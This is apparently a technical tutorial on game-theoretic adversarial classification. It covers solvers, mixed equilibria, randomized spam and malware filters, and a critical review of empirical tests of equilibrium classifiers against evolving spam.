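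The matrix in step 1 never changes, so the solver can factor it once. A Cholesky factorization writes it as UᵀU, where U has only zeros below the diagonal, and each round then needs just two quick triangular solves. Wei and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for data with 30,000 features:

| Instances | Nonzero entries | Second-order cone | Krylov | ADMM with Cholesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
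| 15,000 | 1% | 516 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| 15,000 | 0.1% | 467 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.01% | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 90,000 | 0.01% | 490 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

ADMM is faster than the second-order cone program everywhere, but it is faster than the older Krylov method only in the third row, where an instance has about three nonzero features out of 30,000. With 0.1% or 1% nonzero entries, the Krylov method was faster at every size tested, from 10,000 features up. In the largest tests on data without zeros, the two took similar times when there were at least as many instances as features, but the Krylov method was more than twice as fast when there were half as many instances as features. ADMM is easy to program, but the Krylov method is the better default unless the data are extremely sparse.

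### Checking for a global minimum

Wei and colleagues claim that their solver always finds the global minimum. Their convergence proof shows only that it reaches a stationary point, where the loss has no slope along the sphere. At such a point,

(H + λI) r = b for some number λ.

On a sphere, a stationary point may not be a global minimum. In the one-instance game, w = −1 is also stationary, but it is the worst possible weight, with a loss of 2.25. For a global minimum, H + λI must also be positive semidefinite, a condition that Wang and colleagues included in their 2022 paper.

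The condition works because, for any other point r′ on the sphere,

loss(r′) − loss(r) = (r′ − r)·(H + λI)(r′ − r).

If H + λI is positive semidefinite, the right side is never negative, so no other point is better.

A solver can stop at a suboptimal local minimum even with only two instances. Suppose both have x = 1, their true values are 1.5 and −0.5, the adversaries' targets are 2 and −2, and γ = 1. The best weight is w = 1, because the adversaries then move the features to 1.5 and −0.5 and the learner's loss is zero. The exaggerated targets help the learner by separating two instances that looked identical. But w = −1 is a local minimum with a loss of 2, and ADMM converges to it when started from w = −2 with ρ = 10 and v = 0. Raising ρ doesn't help, since ADMM converges to w = −1 from nearby starting points for every ρ above about 2.4.

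Here H is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 2. At w = 1, λ is 0 and the condition holds. At w = −1, λ is −1, which leaves −0.5 and 1 on the diagonal, so the condition fails.

To get from a stationary point to a global minimum, Wei and colleagues rely on a strong duality theorem, which would make a certain lower bound on the loss exact. The theorem is false for the problem they state. Its proof allows a multiplier to have either sign, but a negative multiplier makes the bound minus infinity. The bound equals the lowest loss over the whole ball, including its interior. If the true values in the example are 1.25 and −0.75, the bound is 0, but the lowest loss on the sphere is 0.125.

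In the experiments, ADMM did match the second-order cone program closely, with relative differences in loss below 0.0001 on three real datasets. That is good evidence for those datasets, but anyone who uses the solver on other data should check the result:

1. Compute λ = r·(b − Hr).
2. Find the smallest eigenvalue of H + λI.
3. If it is zero or positive, the solution is globally optimal. If it is −ε for some small ε, the loss is within 4ε of the minimum.
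4. If it is clearly negative, take the corresponding eigenvector d, scaled to length one, and restart from r − 2(r·d)d.

The restart point is the mirror image of r, so it is still on the sphere. By the formula for loss(r′) − loss(r), it has a lower loss than r unless r·d is zero. In the example, restarting moves the solver directly from w = −1 to w = 1.

### When the adversary has several best responses

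In the squared-loss game, the adversary has only one best response to each w. In games where it has several, the learner can assume the adversary breaks ties in the learner's favour (the optimistic version of the bilevel program) or against the learner (the pessimistic version).

The choice matters only if the tied responses give the learner different losses. This can happen with the worst-case loss and a penalty on changes. In the hinge-loss game without an equilibrium, an adversary who faces w ≈ 1.172 is indifferent between leaving the message alone and shifting it by −0.293. If the learner's loss doesn't include the adversary's penalty, it is 0.069 in the first case and 0.240 in the second. An optimistic learner would choose 1.172. A pessimistic one would choose a slightly higher value, such as 1.18, where the adversary strictly prefers to leave the message alone. This raises the loss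 only to 0.070 and avoids the risk of 0.240.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which ties can occur. The adversary chooses the parameters of a probability distribution that generates messages. Two settings of these parameters may give the adversary the same total loss but give individual messages different scores, so the choice between them may matter to the learner. However, the model doesn't require the generated messages to resemble real ones, so the adversary may produce text that no spammer would send.

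*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, addresses this by restricting how the adversary can change the data. The adversary starts from real messages, which a language model has turned into vectors. Each changed vector must have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of at least δ with the original. In the paper's example, a spam message warns that the reader's account has been compromised. A reworded warning has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and a string of random letters has 0.735. An unrestricted adversary would prefer the random letters because they evade the classifier better, but setting δ to 0.9 rules them out.

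Benfield and colleagues prove that this adversary can have several best responses, because some changes to a message leave its score the same. These ties don't affect the learner. Each message has its own limit on changes, and the adversary's logistic loss always moves in one direction as the score rises, so all the best versions of a message have the same score. The learner's loss depends only on the score, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions of this model are the same.

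Another problem is that the similarity limit restricts a vector's direction but not its length. If some allowed direction gives a spam message a negative score, the adversary can always do better by making the vector longer. If every allowed direction gives a positive score, it can always do better by making the vector shorter. Except in borderline cases, the adversary therefore has no best response.

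Fixing the length of each vector solves this and makes the model much simpler. The best attack on a spam message then rotates its vector away from w by the largest allowed angle, and the score becomes

‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(φ + arccos δ),

where φ is the angle between w and the original vector x. (If the two angles add up to more than 180°, the adversary stops at 180°.) The learner can put this formula into its own objective, as in adversarial training with a known worst attack. The largest allowed angle is about 26° for δ = 0.9 and 2.6° for δ = 0.999, the loosest and tightest thresholds in the experiments.

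Benfield and colleagues instead solve a system of equations and inequalities that a local optimum should satisfy. They use the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which reduces the squared errors of all the conditions at once. Over 100 random starting points, the resulting classifiers varied much less than those from the 2024 model.

However, one of the equations sets the learner's slope in w to zero while holding the data fixed, which is the learner's condition for a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A leader's best weights generally don't satisfy this condition. In the one-message game, for example, the leader chooses w ≈ 0.306, which doesn't satisfy it. The condition applies to a leader only under technical assumptions that the one-message game doesn't meet.

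One can test any solver meant to find the leader's solution by computing the adversary's best response to the returned weights and recording the learner's cost, then repeating both steps with slightly different weights. If the cost falls, the returned weights are not optimal for a learner who commits first.

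## Randomizing when no fixed pair is stable

In the word-deletion game, no fixed pair of choices is stable, because a message either contains the word or doesn't. But the spammer can delete the word from some messages and keep it in others.

At a weight of 0.4, the spammer is indifferent between keeping and deleting the word. If the spammer keeps it in a share π of the messages, the learner's best weight is π/(1 + π), which equals 0.4 when π = 2/3. So when the learner uses a weight of 0.4 and the spammer deletes the word from one message in three, neither can do better by changing alone. This is a mixed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which a player may choose a probability distribution instead of a single action.

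### Glicksberg's theorem

Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has at least one mixed equilibrium if both players' sets of choices are compact and both costs are continuous. The earlier existence test also required convexity, which randomization supplies. A player's expected cost is linear in the probabilities. For example, if one distribution has an expected cost of 2 and another has an expected cost of 4, tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected cost of 3. The set of all distributions is also convex, even if the only underlying choices are to keep a word or delete it. Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, so Nash's argument for finite lists of actions also works for a continuous range of weights or attacks.

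The theorem allows both players to randomize, but the learner can use a single classifier if its cost is convex in its weights, because the cost of the average of several weight vectors is no higher than the expected cost of drawing one of them at random. This is the case in the word-deletion game. In the hinge-loss game without a pure equilibrium, the learner also uses a single weight, w ≈ 1.172, while the adversary shifts the feature by −0.293 about one time in six and otherwise leaves it alone.

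*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for zero-sum games. If the loss and the parameter set are convex, the best single classifier guarantees as low a loss as the best random mixture. But the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, isn't convex, and averaging the weights of two useful classifiers can produce a useless one. A learner who wants to make fewer mistakes may therefore gain by randomizing. The paper also cites proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss under attack, which limits the value of the convex result.

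### Drawing a filter for each message

A randomized classifier consists of several ordinary classifiers and a probability for each. For every message, it draws one of them and uses that classifier's label. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, distinguish this from voting, which always returns the majority's label and is therefore just another fixed classifier. They assume that the adversary knows the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn.

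An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how choosing a classifier at random can help. Suppose half of all messages are legitimate and have a feature value of 0, and the rest are spam, with values of −1 and 1 equally common. The adversary can change any message's value by up to 1. One filter blocks messages above ½, and another blocks messages below −½.

The adversary always moves spam to 0, where both filters let it through. It can also move legitimate messages to 1 or to −1, and the resulting error rates are:

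| Legitimate mail moves to | Filter blocks above ½ | Filter blocks below −½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½ |
| −1 | ½ | 1 |

If the learner always uses the same filter, the adversary can make it misclassify every message. If the learner uses the first filter with probability q, the error rate is q + ½(1 − q) in the first row and ½q + (1 − q) in the second. Both rates are ¾ when q = ½. The adversary also has to randomize, sending half of the legitimate messages each way. If it always moved them to 1, the learner would switch to the second filter and cut the error rate to ½.

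However, this mixture is best only if these two filters are the only options. A filter that lets everything through makes mistakes only on spam, so its error rate is ½ whatever the adversary does. If the adversary moves all messages to 0, no filter can do better. So when all filters are allowed, the game has a pure equilibrium with a lower error rate than the mixture. Before adopting a mixture, it's worth checking whether it looks better only because a better single classifier was left out.

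### Linear programming and larger menus

For a finite menu of classifiers and attacks, let Mᵢⱼ be the learner's loss when attack i meets classifier j. In a zero-sum game, the learner's best probabilities qⱼ solve a linear program:

minimize v, subject to Σⱼ qⱼ Mᵢⱼ ≤ v for every attack i, qⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ qⱼ = 1.

Here v is the loss under the worst attack on the list. The dual of this linear program gives the adversary's probabilities. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses this method with a set of state-of-the-art attacks and defences, and notes that the time to solve the program grows polynomially. When the two players' objectives are not exact opposites, a linear program is generally not enough.

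One can then enlarge the menu with best responses:

1. Solve the linear program for the current menu.
2. Look for the best attack on the learner's mixture and the best single classifier against the adversary's mixture.
3. If either improves on v for its player, add it to the menu and go back to step 1.
4. If neither does, stop, because the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

The last step repeats the exploitability check, which is only as reliable as the searches in step 2. Meunier and colleagues point out that finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard. If a weak search misses an attack, the procedure stops too early and reports a loss that is too low.

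Meunier and colleagues also give an algorithm for a fixed list of classifiers and a continuous range of attacks. In each round, it finds the worst attack on the current mixture and moves probability away from the classifiers that do badly against it. For four classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, the convergence theorem guarantees a result within 0.01 of the optimum only after 160,000 rounds, even if the algorithm finds the worst attack exactly in every round.

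### When every classifier and attack is available

Pinot and colleagues consider a much larger game, in which the learner may use any classifier with a continuous score function. The adversary may move each point by up to ε to raise the error rate, and incurs a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for each point it moves. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium.

The adversary moves only the points that it can get across the classifier's boundary, because any other move incurs the penalty without changing how the point is classified. It moves all the positive points within ε of the boundary on the positive side to the other side, which leaves only negative points in that strip. The learner can then reduce its error by labeling the strip negative, but then the old attack no longer works. The same happens if the penalty depends on how far the points move.

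The theorem does not account for the case where one label is more likely than the other at every point. A classifier that always chooses that label has no decision boundary for the adversary to exploit, so this classifier and the unaltered data form a pure equilibrium.

The result also depends on the penalty for moving points. Without one, the adversary loses nothing by pushing every point towards the boundary, including those it can't get across. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves: the attack doesn't change the best boundary, so the players are in equilibrium. The game of Balcan and colleagues also has no penalty for changing data, and it has a pure equilibrium.

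Pinot and colleagues' second theorem shows how to improve on a single classifier by mixing it with the best response to its worst attack. Suppose λ = 0.4 and the mixture uses the original classifier 70% of the time. Before, the adversary gained 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from each point it moved across the boundary. Now the move fools only the original classifier, so the gain is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the adversary leaves the point alone, the new classifier gets it wrong 30% of the time, which is also worth 0.3. Points slightly further from the boundary are now open to attack, because the adversary can move them into the strip where the new classifier is wrong. But such an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, which isn't worth the penalty of 0.4. The argument works whenever the original classifier's probability is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ. (The exception is again the classifier with no boundary.)

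Pinot and colleagues left open whether a mixed equilibrium exists. Glicksberg's theorem doesn't settle this, because the zero-one loss jumps at the decision boundary. Meunier and colleagues answer the question for an adversary whose changes are limited in size but not penalized. They assume a bounded loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. The zero-one loss does this if a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. Min-max then equals max-min when both players can randomize, and for any δ > 0 there is a pair of mixed strategies in which the learner's worst-case loss is within δ of the value of the game. An exact equilibrium exists if the list of classifiers is finite, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the parameters change. The zero-one loss generally doesn't satisfy that last condition.

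The benefit for neural networks is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Pinot and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 55% by adding a second network to an adversarially trained one, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks against attacks of the same size and gained only a little over one percentage point. Training two networks took four times as long as training one, and training four took twelve times as long. The two studies used different training methods, and Meunier and colleagues also tested against a stronger family of attacks with several restarts. The 13-point gain is therefore probably not typical. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) goes further by searching for a distribution over attacks as well as one over classifiers.

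### Noise around a single classifier

In the randomized prediction games of Rota Bulò and colleagues, each player chooses the parameters of a distribution from a given family. In their main example, the learner chooses the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each weight, then draws the weight from it. The adversary does the same for each feature of each message.

Restricting each player to one family of distributions, such as Gaussians, removes the convexity that is automatic in Glicksberg's theorem, because a mixture of two different Gaussians isn't a Gaussian. Rota Bulò and colleagues therefore assume that the parameter sets are compact and convex, that the expected costs are continuous, and that each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in its own parameters. A function is quasi-convex if the set of points where it is below any given level is convex. Under these assumptions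 an equilibrium exists. It is unique if the expected costs also satisfy a curvature inequality like the one for definite choices, with means and standard deviations in place of weights and features.

For a support vector machine, the learner has the hinge loss and the adversary has the hinge loss with the labels reversed. The solver needs the average hinge loss over all the random draws, which has no simple formula. Rota Bulò and colleagues approximate it by treating s = 1 − yz as Gaussian, which is reasonable when the score z adds up many features. If s has mean m and standard deviation σ, then

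average of max(0, s) = m Φ(m/σ) + σ φ(m/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. The extragradient method can then search for equilibrium means and standard deviations.

The formula also shows that noise raises the average loss. A message on the margin, with m = 0, has no loss if σ = 0 and an average loss of about 0.2 if σ = 0.5. Each player minimizes a function that is convex in its own choices, so each would choose as little noise as the rules allow. Rota Bulò and colleagues set a minimum variance of 0.001 for features on a scale from 0 to 1 and of one millionth for the weights. The strategies stay random only because of these limits. With bounded choices, the game passes the existence test without noise, so it doesn't need randomization to have an equilibrium.

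### A random alarm threshold

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) studies a detection game in which randomization is usually needed. The adversary chooses among a finite number of behaviours, each with a known reward. If detected, it keeps the reward but loses c_d to the learner. The learner loses c_fa for each false alarm.

If n behaviours are possible, there are 2ⁿ classifiers, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner can do just as well using only n + 1 of them. Each of these flags a behaviour if the adversary's reward from it would reach some threshold. The boundary therefore depends on the adversary's rewards, whereas logistic regression fixes the boundary's shape in advance.

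Suppose each computer sends 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 emails a day. If the computer is infected, these volumes are worth 1, 2 or 3 respectively to whoever controls it. One computer in five is infected, c_d = 4 and c_fa = 2. The equilibrium is as follows.

| Emails per day | Share of uninfected machines | Share of infected machines | Chance of an alarm | Controller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
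| 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 60% | 25% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 |

The learner sets the threshold at 2,000 with probability ¼, sets it at 3,000 with probability ¼, and otherwise raises no alarm. Each step up in volume earns the controller 1 more but adds ¼ to the chance of losing 4, so all three volumes give the controller the same expected payoff. In general, the learner chooses each threshold inside its range with probability equal to the increase in reward at that point divided by c_d.

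The infected machines partly imitate the uninfected ones. The fraction of infected machines that send 2,000 emails is twice the fraction of uninfected machines that do, and the same is true at 3,000. At this ratio, the expected benefit of an alarm equals its expected cost. The ratio is given by (1 − p)c_fa / (p c_d), where p is the share of all machines that are infected.

False alarms make the game non-zero-sum, but the adversary can't affect the learner's loss from them. Its best responses are therefore the same as in a zero-sum game, and a linear program gives the learner's strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that finds all equilibria by trying each possible lowest threshold. They acknowledge that the model doesn't suit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them, since the spammer then gets no reward.

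### What the adversary gains by seeing the choice

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of secrecy with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The adversary can't access the learner's model, so it designs altered images against a surrogate model of its own and hopes that they also fool the target. Each player chooses between an ordinary model and a defended one, meaning a model built to resist such attacks. For one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target misclassified these percentages of images:

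| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended target does better against both surrogates, so the learner always uses it. The adversary replies with a defended surrogate, and this is a pure equilibrium. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the better target depends on the surrogate. If the learner uses an ordinary model with probability q, the two surrogates do equally well when

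58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 21.53% and an error rate of 36.07%. The adversary uses an ordinary surrogate 5.28% of the time.

A defender may leave a model undefended on purpose because ordinary models are more accurate on unaltered images, with an error rate of 24.22% on ImageNet compared with 28.34% for defended ones. If one counts only the errors that the attack adds, the defended target does better against both surrogates and the equilibrium is pure.

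Fenaux and colleagues then let the adversary see the learner's choice. On CIFAR-10 this changes nothing. On ImageNet, the learner's best choice when the adversary can see it is the defended model, and the error rate rises by 0.34 percentage points to 36.41%, or about 17 more errors on the 5,000 test images. If the adversary can also choose among all nine attacks, the increase is 0.18 points. When each attack is considered separately, seeing the choice helps the adversary in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

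Fenaux and colleagues interpret these differences as a loss of security caused by transparency, but their transparent learner isn't allowed to randomize. The loss comes from revealing which model is in use. A learner who published the figure of 21.53% but kept each draw secret would lose nothing, because either surrogate would still produce an error rate of 36.07%.

If the learner keeps randomizing and the adversary sees every draw, the result is worse than with a fixed choice. The adversary matches its surrogate to the target each time, and the error rate is

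0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 41.09%.

Always using the defended model would have kept it at 36.41%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. An image that fools only the ordinary model has a 21.53% chance of succeeding on the first try, and about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries if the learner makes a new draw each time. The equilibrium error rate is an average over images and draws, so it does not limit the chance of error on a particular image. For example, an image that fools both models succeeds every time.

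## Judging whether an equilibrium classifier does better

An equilibrium classifier is worth using only if it makes fewer mistakes on real data than an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. Solver results don't show whether it does, because they measure only the players' costs inside the game. Wei and colleagues, for instance, ran their solver on real wine and insurance data, but they simulated the manipulation and compared objective values and running times.

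Dated email makes a more informative test, because a researcher can train a filter on the oldest messages and measure how well it detects the spam that was actually sent later.

### Four collections of email

Brückner and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2012. They used 169,612 messages from an email service provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from their own mailboxes, and 75,496 from a public benchmark, TREC 2007. The first three collections each cover three to seven years, and TREC 2007 covers three months.

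They measured performance by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 has an F-measure of about 0.85.

For each collection, they trained every method 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part. They then split the later mail into 20 consecutive periods and compared the methods in each period with a paired t-test, which gives 80 comparisons across the collections for each pair of methods. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 and significantly worse in 2. Both were also compared with a worst-case method designed for a spammer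 who deletes up to 25 words per message. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than this method in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5, and the Nash support vector machine was significantly better in 57 and significantly worse in 3.

One baseline has the same trigonometric loss as the Nash support vector machine but no adversary. It lost to the Nash version by 74 to 2, so the new loss function doesn't explain the gain.

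On TREC 2007, the methods performed about equally well, with the Nash support vector machine slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues think this is because spam hardly changed in the short period the data covers. The advantage on the provider's mail also shrank as they increased the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200. They conclude that the game models help most with small and medium-sized samples, whereas a large provider has larger ones.

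### Strategy or drift

These results show that the Nash filters held up better over time than the ordinary ones, but not that spammers were playing the equilibrium. Mail changes for many reasons, such as new products, campaigns and legitimate senders, and a filter that relies less on any particular word will handle all of these changes better.

If spammers' strategy were the explanation, one might expect the order of moves to matter. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested whether it does on the same four collections, again with 400 training messages and 20 later periods. The table lists each game model's significant wins and losses.

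| Model | Against logistic regression | Against support vector machine | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 57–5 | 69–6 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 48–6 | 54–6 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 29–0 | 50–8 | 2–57 |

The Stackelberg filter with the logistic loss and the Nash filter perform almost equally well, and in 50 of the 80 comparisons they do not differ significantly. Either the order of moves matters little for spam, or testing on later mail is not sensitive enough to detect its effect. The worst-case model does clearly worse than the Nash filter, which supports Brückner and Scheffer's original objection that minimax strategies are too pessimistic for this problem.

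The linear-loss result suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. In that game, the attack lowers every score by the same amount, and the learner trains on the lowered scores. In use, the scores are not lowered in this way, so the filter blocks messages more readily. Training ordinary logistic regression with a fixed offset and then removing the offset could have much the same effect. Such a filter would be a demanding baseline and take little compute to train, but neither paper includes it.

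The two papers also report conflicting baseline results. On the same collections, logistic regression beat the support vector machine by 44 wins to 6 in the 2011 paper and lost by 40 to 2 in the 2012 paper. Tuning is a likely cause. The 2011 paper chose the regularization by cross-validation within the 400 training messages, while the 2012 paper tuned the game models on slightly later mail. Such a large reversal between two standard methods is a reason not to read too much into the win counts.

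Finally, every filter in these tests was trained once on the oldest mail and then not updated, in some cases for years. A provider would normally retrain its filter, so it needs to know how an equilibrium filter compares with an ordinary one that gets fresh examples every week. These experiments don't test that.

### The price of preparing for an attack

An equilibrium filter gives something up if the expected attack doesn't come. To measure this, Brückner and colleagues simulated the adversary. The learner computed its equilibrium weights from one sample of 400 messages, and the adversary computed its equilibrium changes from another. They then tested an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on the adversary's sample, with and without the changes, and repeated this 100 times. The F-measures for logistic regression were:

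| Collection | Unchanged mail, ordinary | Unchanged mail, Nash | Attacked mail, ordinary | Attacked mail, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter performs almost the same with and without the attack, but its F-measure is 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter's without the attack and only 0.013 higher with it. Its average F-measure is therefore higher only if the probability of the attack is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, this threshold is about 14%. The Nash support vector machine offers a better trade-off on the provider's mail, where it loses 0.016 without the attack and gains 0.011 with it.

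The attack in this experiment comes from the same model as the defence, with the same loss functions and the same penalty on changes. So the experiment can show whether equilibrium weights computed from one sample work against an attack computed from another, but not whether real spammers behave like the model.

The test may also overstate how well the ordinary filter performs. The simulated spammer plays its equilibrium strategy, which is a best response to the Nash weights. A spammer facing an ordinary filter would presumably tailor its changes to that filter. A fairer comparison would compute a separate best response to each filter.

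### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A convincing test would compare an equilibrium classifier with a strong baseline and include attackers that its model does not cover. Few such tests exist, and neither of the two recent tests below meets both requirements.

Benfield and colleagues evaluated their 2025 model, in which the adversary must keep each message similar to the original, on 68,338 emails from the TREC 2006 collection and a large set of genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They trained it on the 2,000 oldest items and tested it on items from later years. They used the language model BERT to turn each text into a vector of 512 numbers.

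They replaced the F-measure with P4, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for both classes, because the F-measure ignores legitimate messages that get through correctly. If 80% of the mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.89 but a P4 of zero. The share of spam in their yearly test sets varied between 20.7% and 39.4%, so using P4 makes the years easier to compare.

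In the main comparison, the restricted model did better than ordinary logistic regression in every year on both datasets, and better than the 2011 Stackelberg model in most years. However, the result plotted for each year is the best from 12 combinations of settings. Someone who has to choose the settings in advance can't select them by their results. Even if the model were no better than logistic regression on average, the best of 12 attempts would usually do better.

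A second set of results avoids this problem. Benfield and colleagues trained the model from 100 random starting points and measured the Euclidean distance between its median score and that of logistic regression. With the settings they used in their final comparison, the distance was about 0.014. If it covers all the yearly scores together, as it appears to, the median score was within about 0.015 of logistic regression's in every year. That difference is small, and the distance doesn't show which model scored higher.

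Logistic regression got worse over time on the emails but not on the Amazon reviews. Benfield and colleagues take this as a possible sign that fake reviewers changed their strategy less. If so, an improvement on the reviews is hard to attribute to anticipating the adversary.

Malware is a harder test, because an altered program still has to run. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, used an attack tool that learns which edits fool a detector, such as appending harmless content or renaming sections of the file. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and attacked it with the tool. They then retrained it on all the successful attacks so far and repeated the process for three to five rounds. The table shows the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector.

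| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Accuracy on unaltered files stayed the same or improved. In the DCRat row, one round of retraining barely helped. The tool found 155 new evasions in each of three successive rounds before the detector stopped it.

Judging from the percentages, though, the test sets are small, with about 50 malicious files per family. If none of 50 files evades a detector, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6%. For Strab, 1.89% corresponds to one file in 53, so the reported hundredfold rise in attempts per evasion, from 31 to 3,118, seems to depend on a single file.

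Jurečková and colleagues describe the end point as an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their evidence is that the attack tool stopped succeeding, which covers only one player and one way of attacking. They didn't measure how much the detector could gain by changing, and they used the same tool to produce both the training and test attacks, so an attacker who makes different edits might still evade detection. They also describe NashAE, an ensemble detector from 2025 that approximates an equilibrium. Its developers tested it on encrypted malware traffic.

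An earlier experiment on images has the same limitation. In *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on the altered images their game produced. The network's error was 3.6% to 6.4% on handwritten digits altered by the same adversary, while networks trained on images from six other sources had errors of 26% to 57%. But only the first network had trained on the attack used in the test.

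The six rival classifiers were also weak. For six of the seven pairs of digits, an ordinary network with no defence had a lower error under attack than any of them, so beating them is not much of an achievement.

A defence tested only against the attack assumed in its own model hasn't been tested very hard. Stronger attacks may partly explain why Meunier and colleagues gained so much less from random mixtures of networks than Pinot and colleagues did.

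### Choosing the adversary's penalty

All the game models need a value for how heavily the adversary is penalized for changing the data, which is ρ_A in the model with separate changes. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this value from real mail. They trained Nash logistic regression on messages from the oldest 2,000, tuned it on the next 2,000 and tested it on the rest.

Tuning worked for the learner's parameter, ρ_L, where the tuned value was close to the best one on all four collections. It failed for ρ_A, which barely affected the F-measure on the tuning messages but affected it much more on later mail. Brückner and colleagues chose ρ_A = 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine because these values generally did best on the tuning messages, but this is weak evidence for them.

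A provider with a long archive could leave a longer gap between the training and tuning mail, for instance by training on one month and tuning on mail from a year later. The tuned value would then reflect every change in the mail, strategic or not. That is acceptable if the provider only wants a filter that keeps working, but the value would not be a measurement of spammers' costs.

Another approach is to convert ρ_A into a quantity people can judge. In the 2011 experiments by Brückner and Scheffer, the modelled sender changed about 32 words per spam message at ρ_A = 4, 22 at 16, 16 at 64, 5 at 256 and fewer than 2 at 1,024. Someone who knows from experience that spammers typically change about five words can rule out the lower values. The conversion has to be redone for each dataset, because the results can differ widely. In the 2012 experiments, Nash logistic regression implied about 54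 changed words per spam message on the provider's mail but 20 on the mailing lists.

If the provider can match old and new versions of the same spam campaign, the model gives a direct estimate. With the linear loss and equal cost factors, the best attack lowers each score by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. Hence

ρ_A ≈ ‖w‖² / (average fall in score),

where w is the filter that the spammer was trying to evade. If ‖w‖² = 4 and the rewritten messages score 0.5 lower on average, ρ_A is about 8. With the logistic loss, one multiplies the result by 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score after rewriting. For messages that end up at a score of zero, this halves the estimate to 4.

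Benfield and colleagues also suggest setting their similarity threshold δ by measuring how similar known originals are to their altered versions. They add that such pairs are rarely available for spam, so they try several values instead.

### Testing the choice

Any estimate of the penalty will be rough, so it's important to know how much a wrong value would worsen the classifier's performance. One can test this by computing the equilibrium weights for several assumed penalties and then letting adversaries with several true penalties respond to each set of weights.

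The one-message game from the section on the order of moves is an example. The learner's cost is still ½(1 − wx)² + ½w², but the adversary's is now wx + (ρ_A/2)(x − 1)². The equilibrium weight is 0.319 for ρ_A = 0.5, 0.430 for ρ_A = 1 and 0.496 for ρ_A = 4. If the adversary plays its best response to the weight the learner actually uses, x = 1 − w/ρ_A, the learner's costs are as follows.

| Assumed penalty | True penalty 0.5 | True penalty 1 | True penalty 4 |
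|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.357 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.377 | 0.282 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.404 | 0.283 |

In this game, overestimating the adversary is much safer than underestimating it. A learner who assumes 0.5 has a cost at most 0.018 above the lowest in each column, while a learner who assumes 4 can have a cost 0.177 above it.

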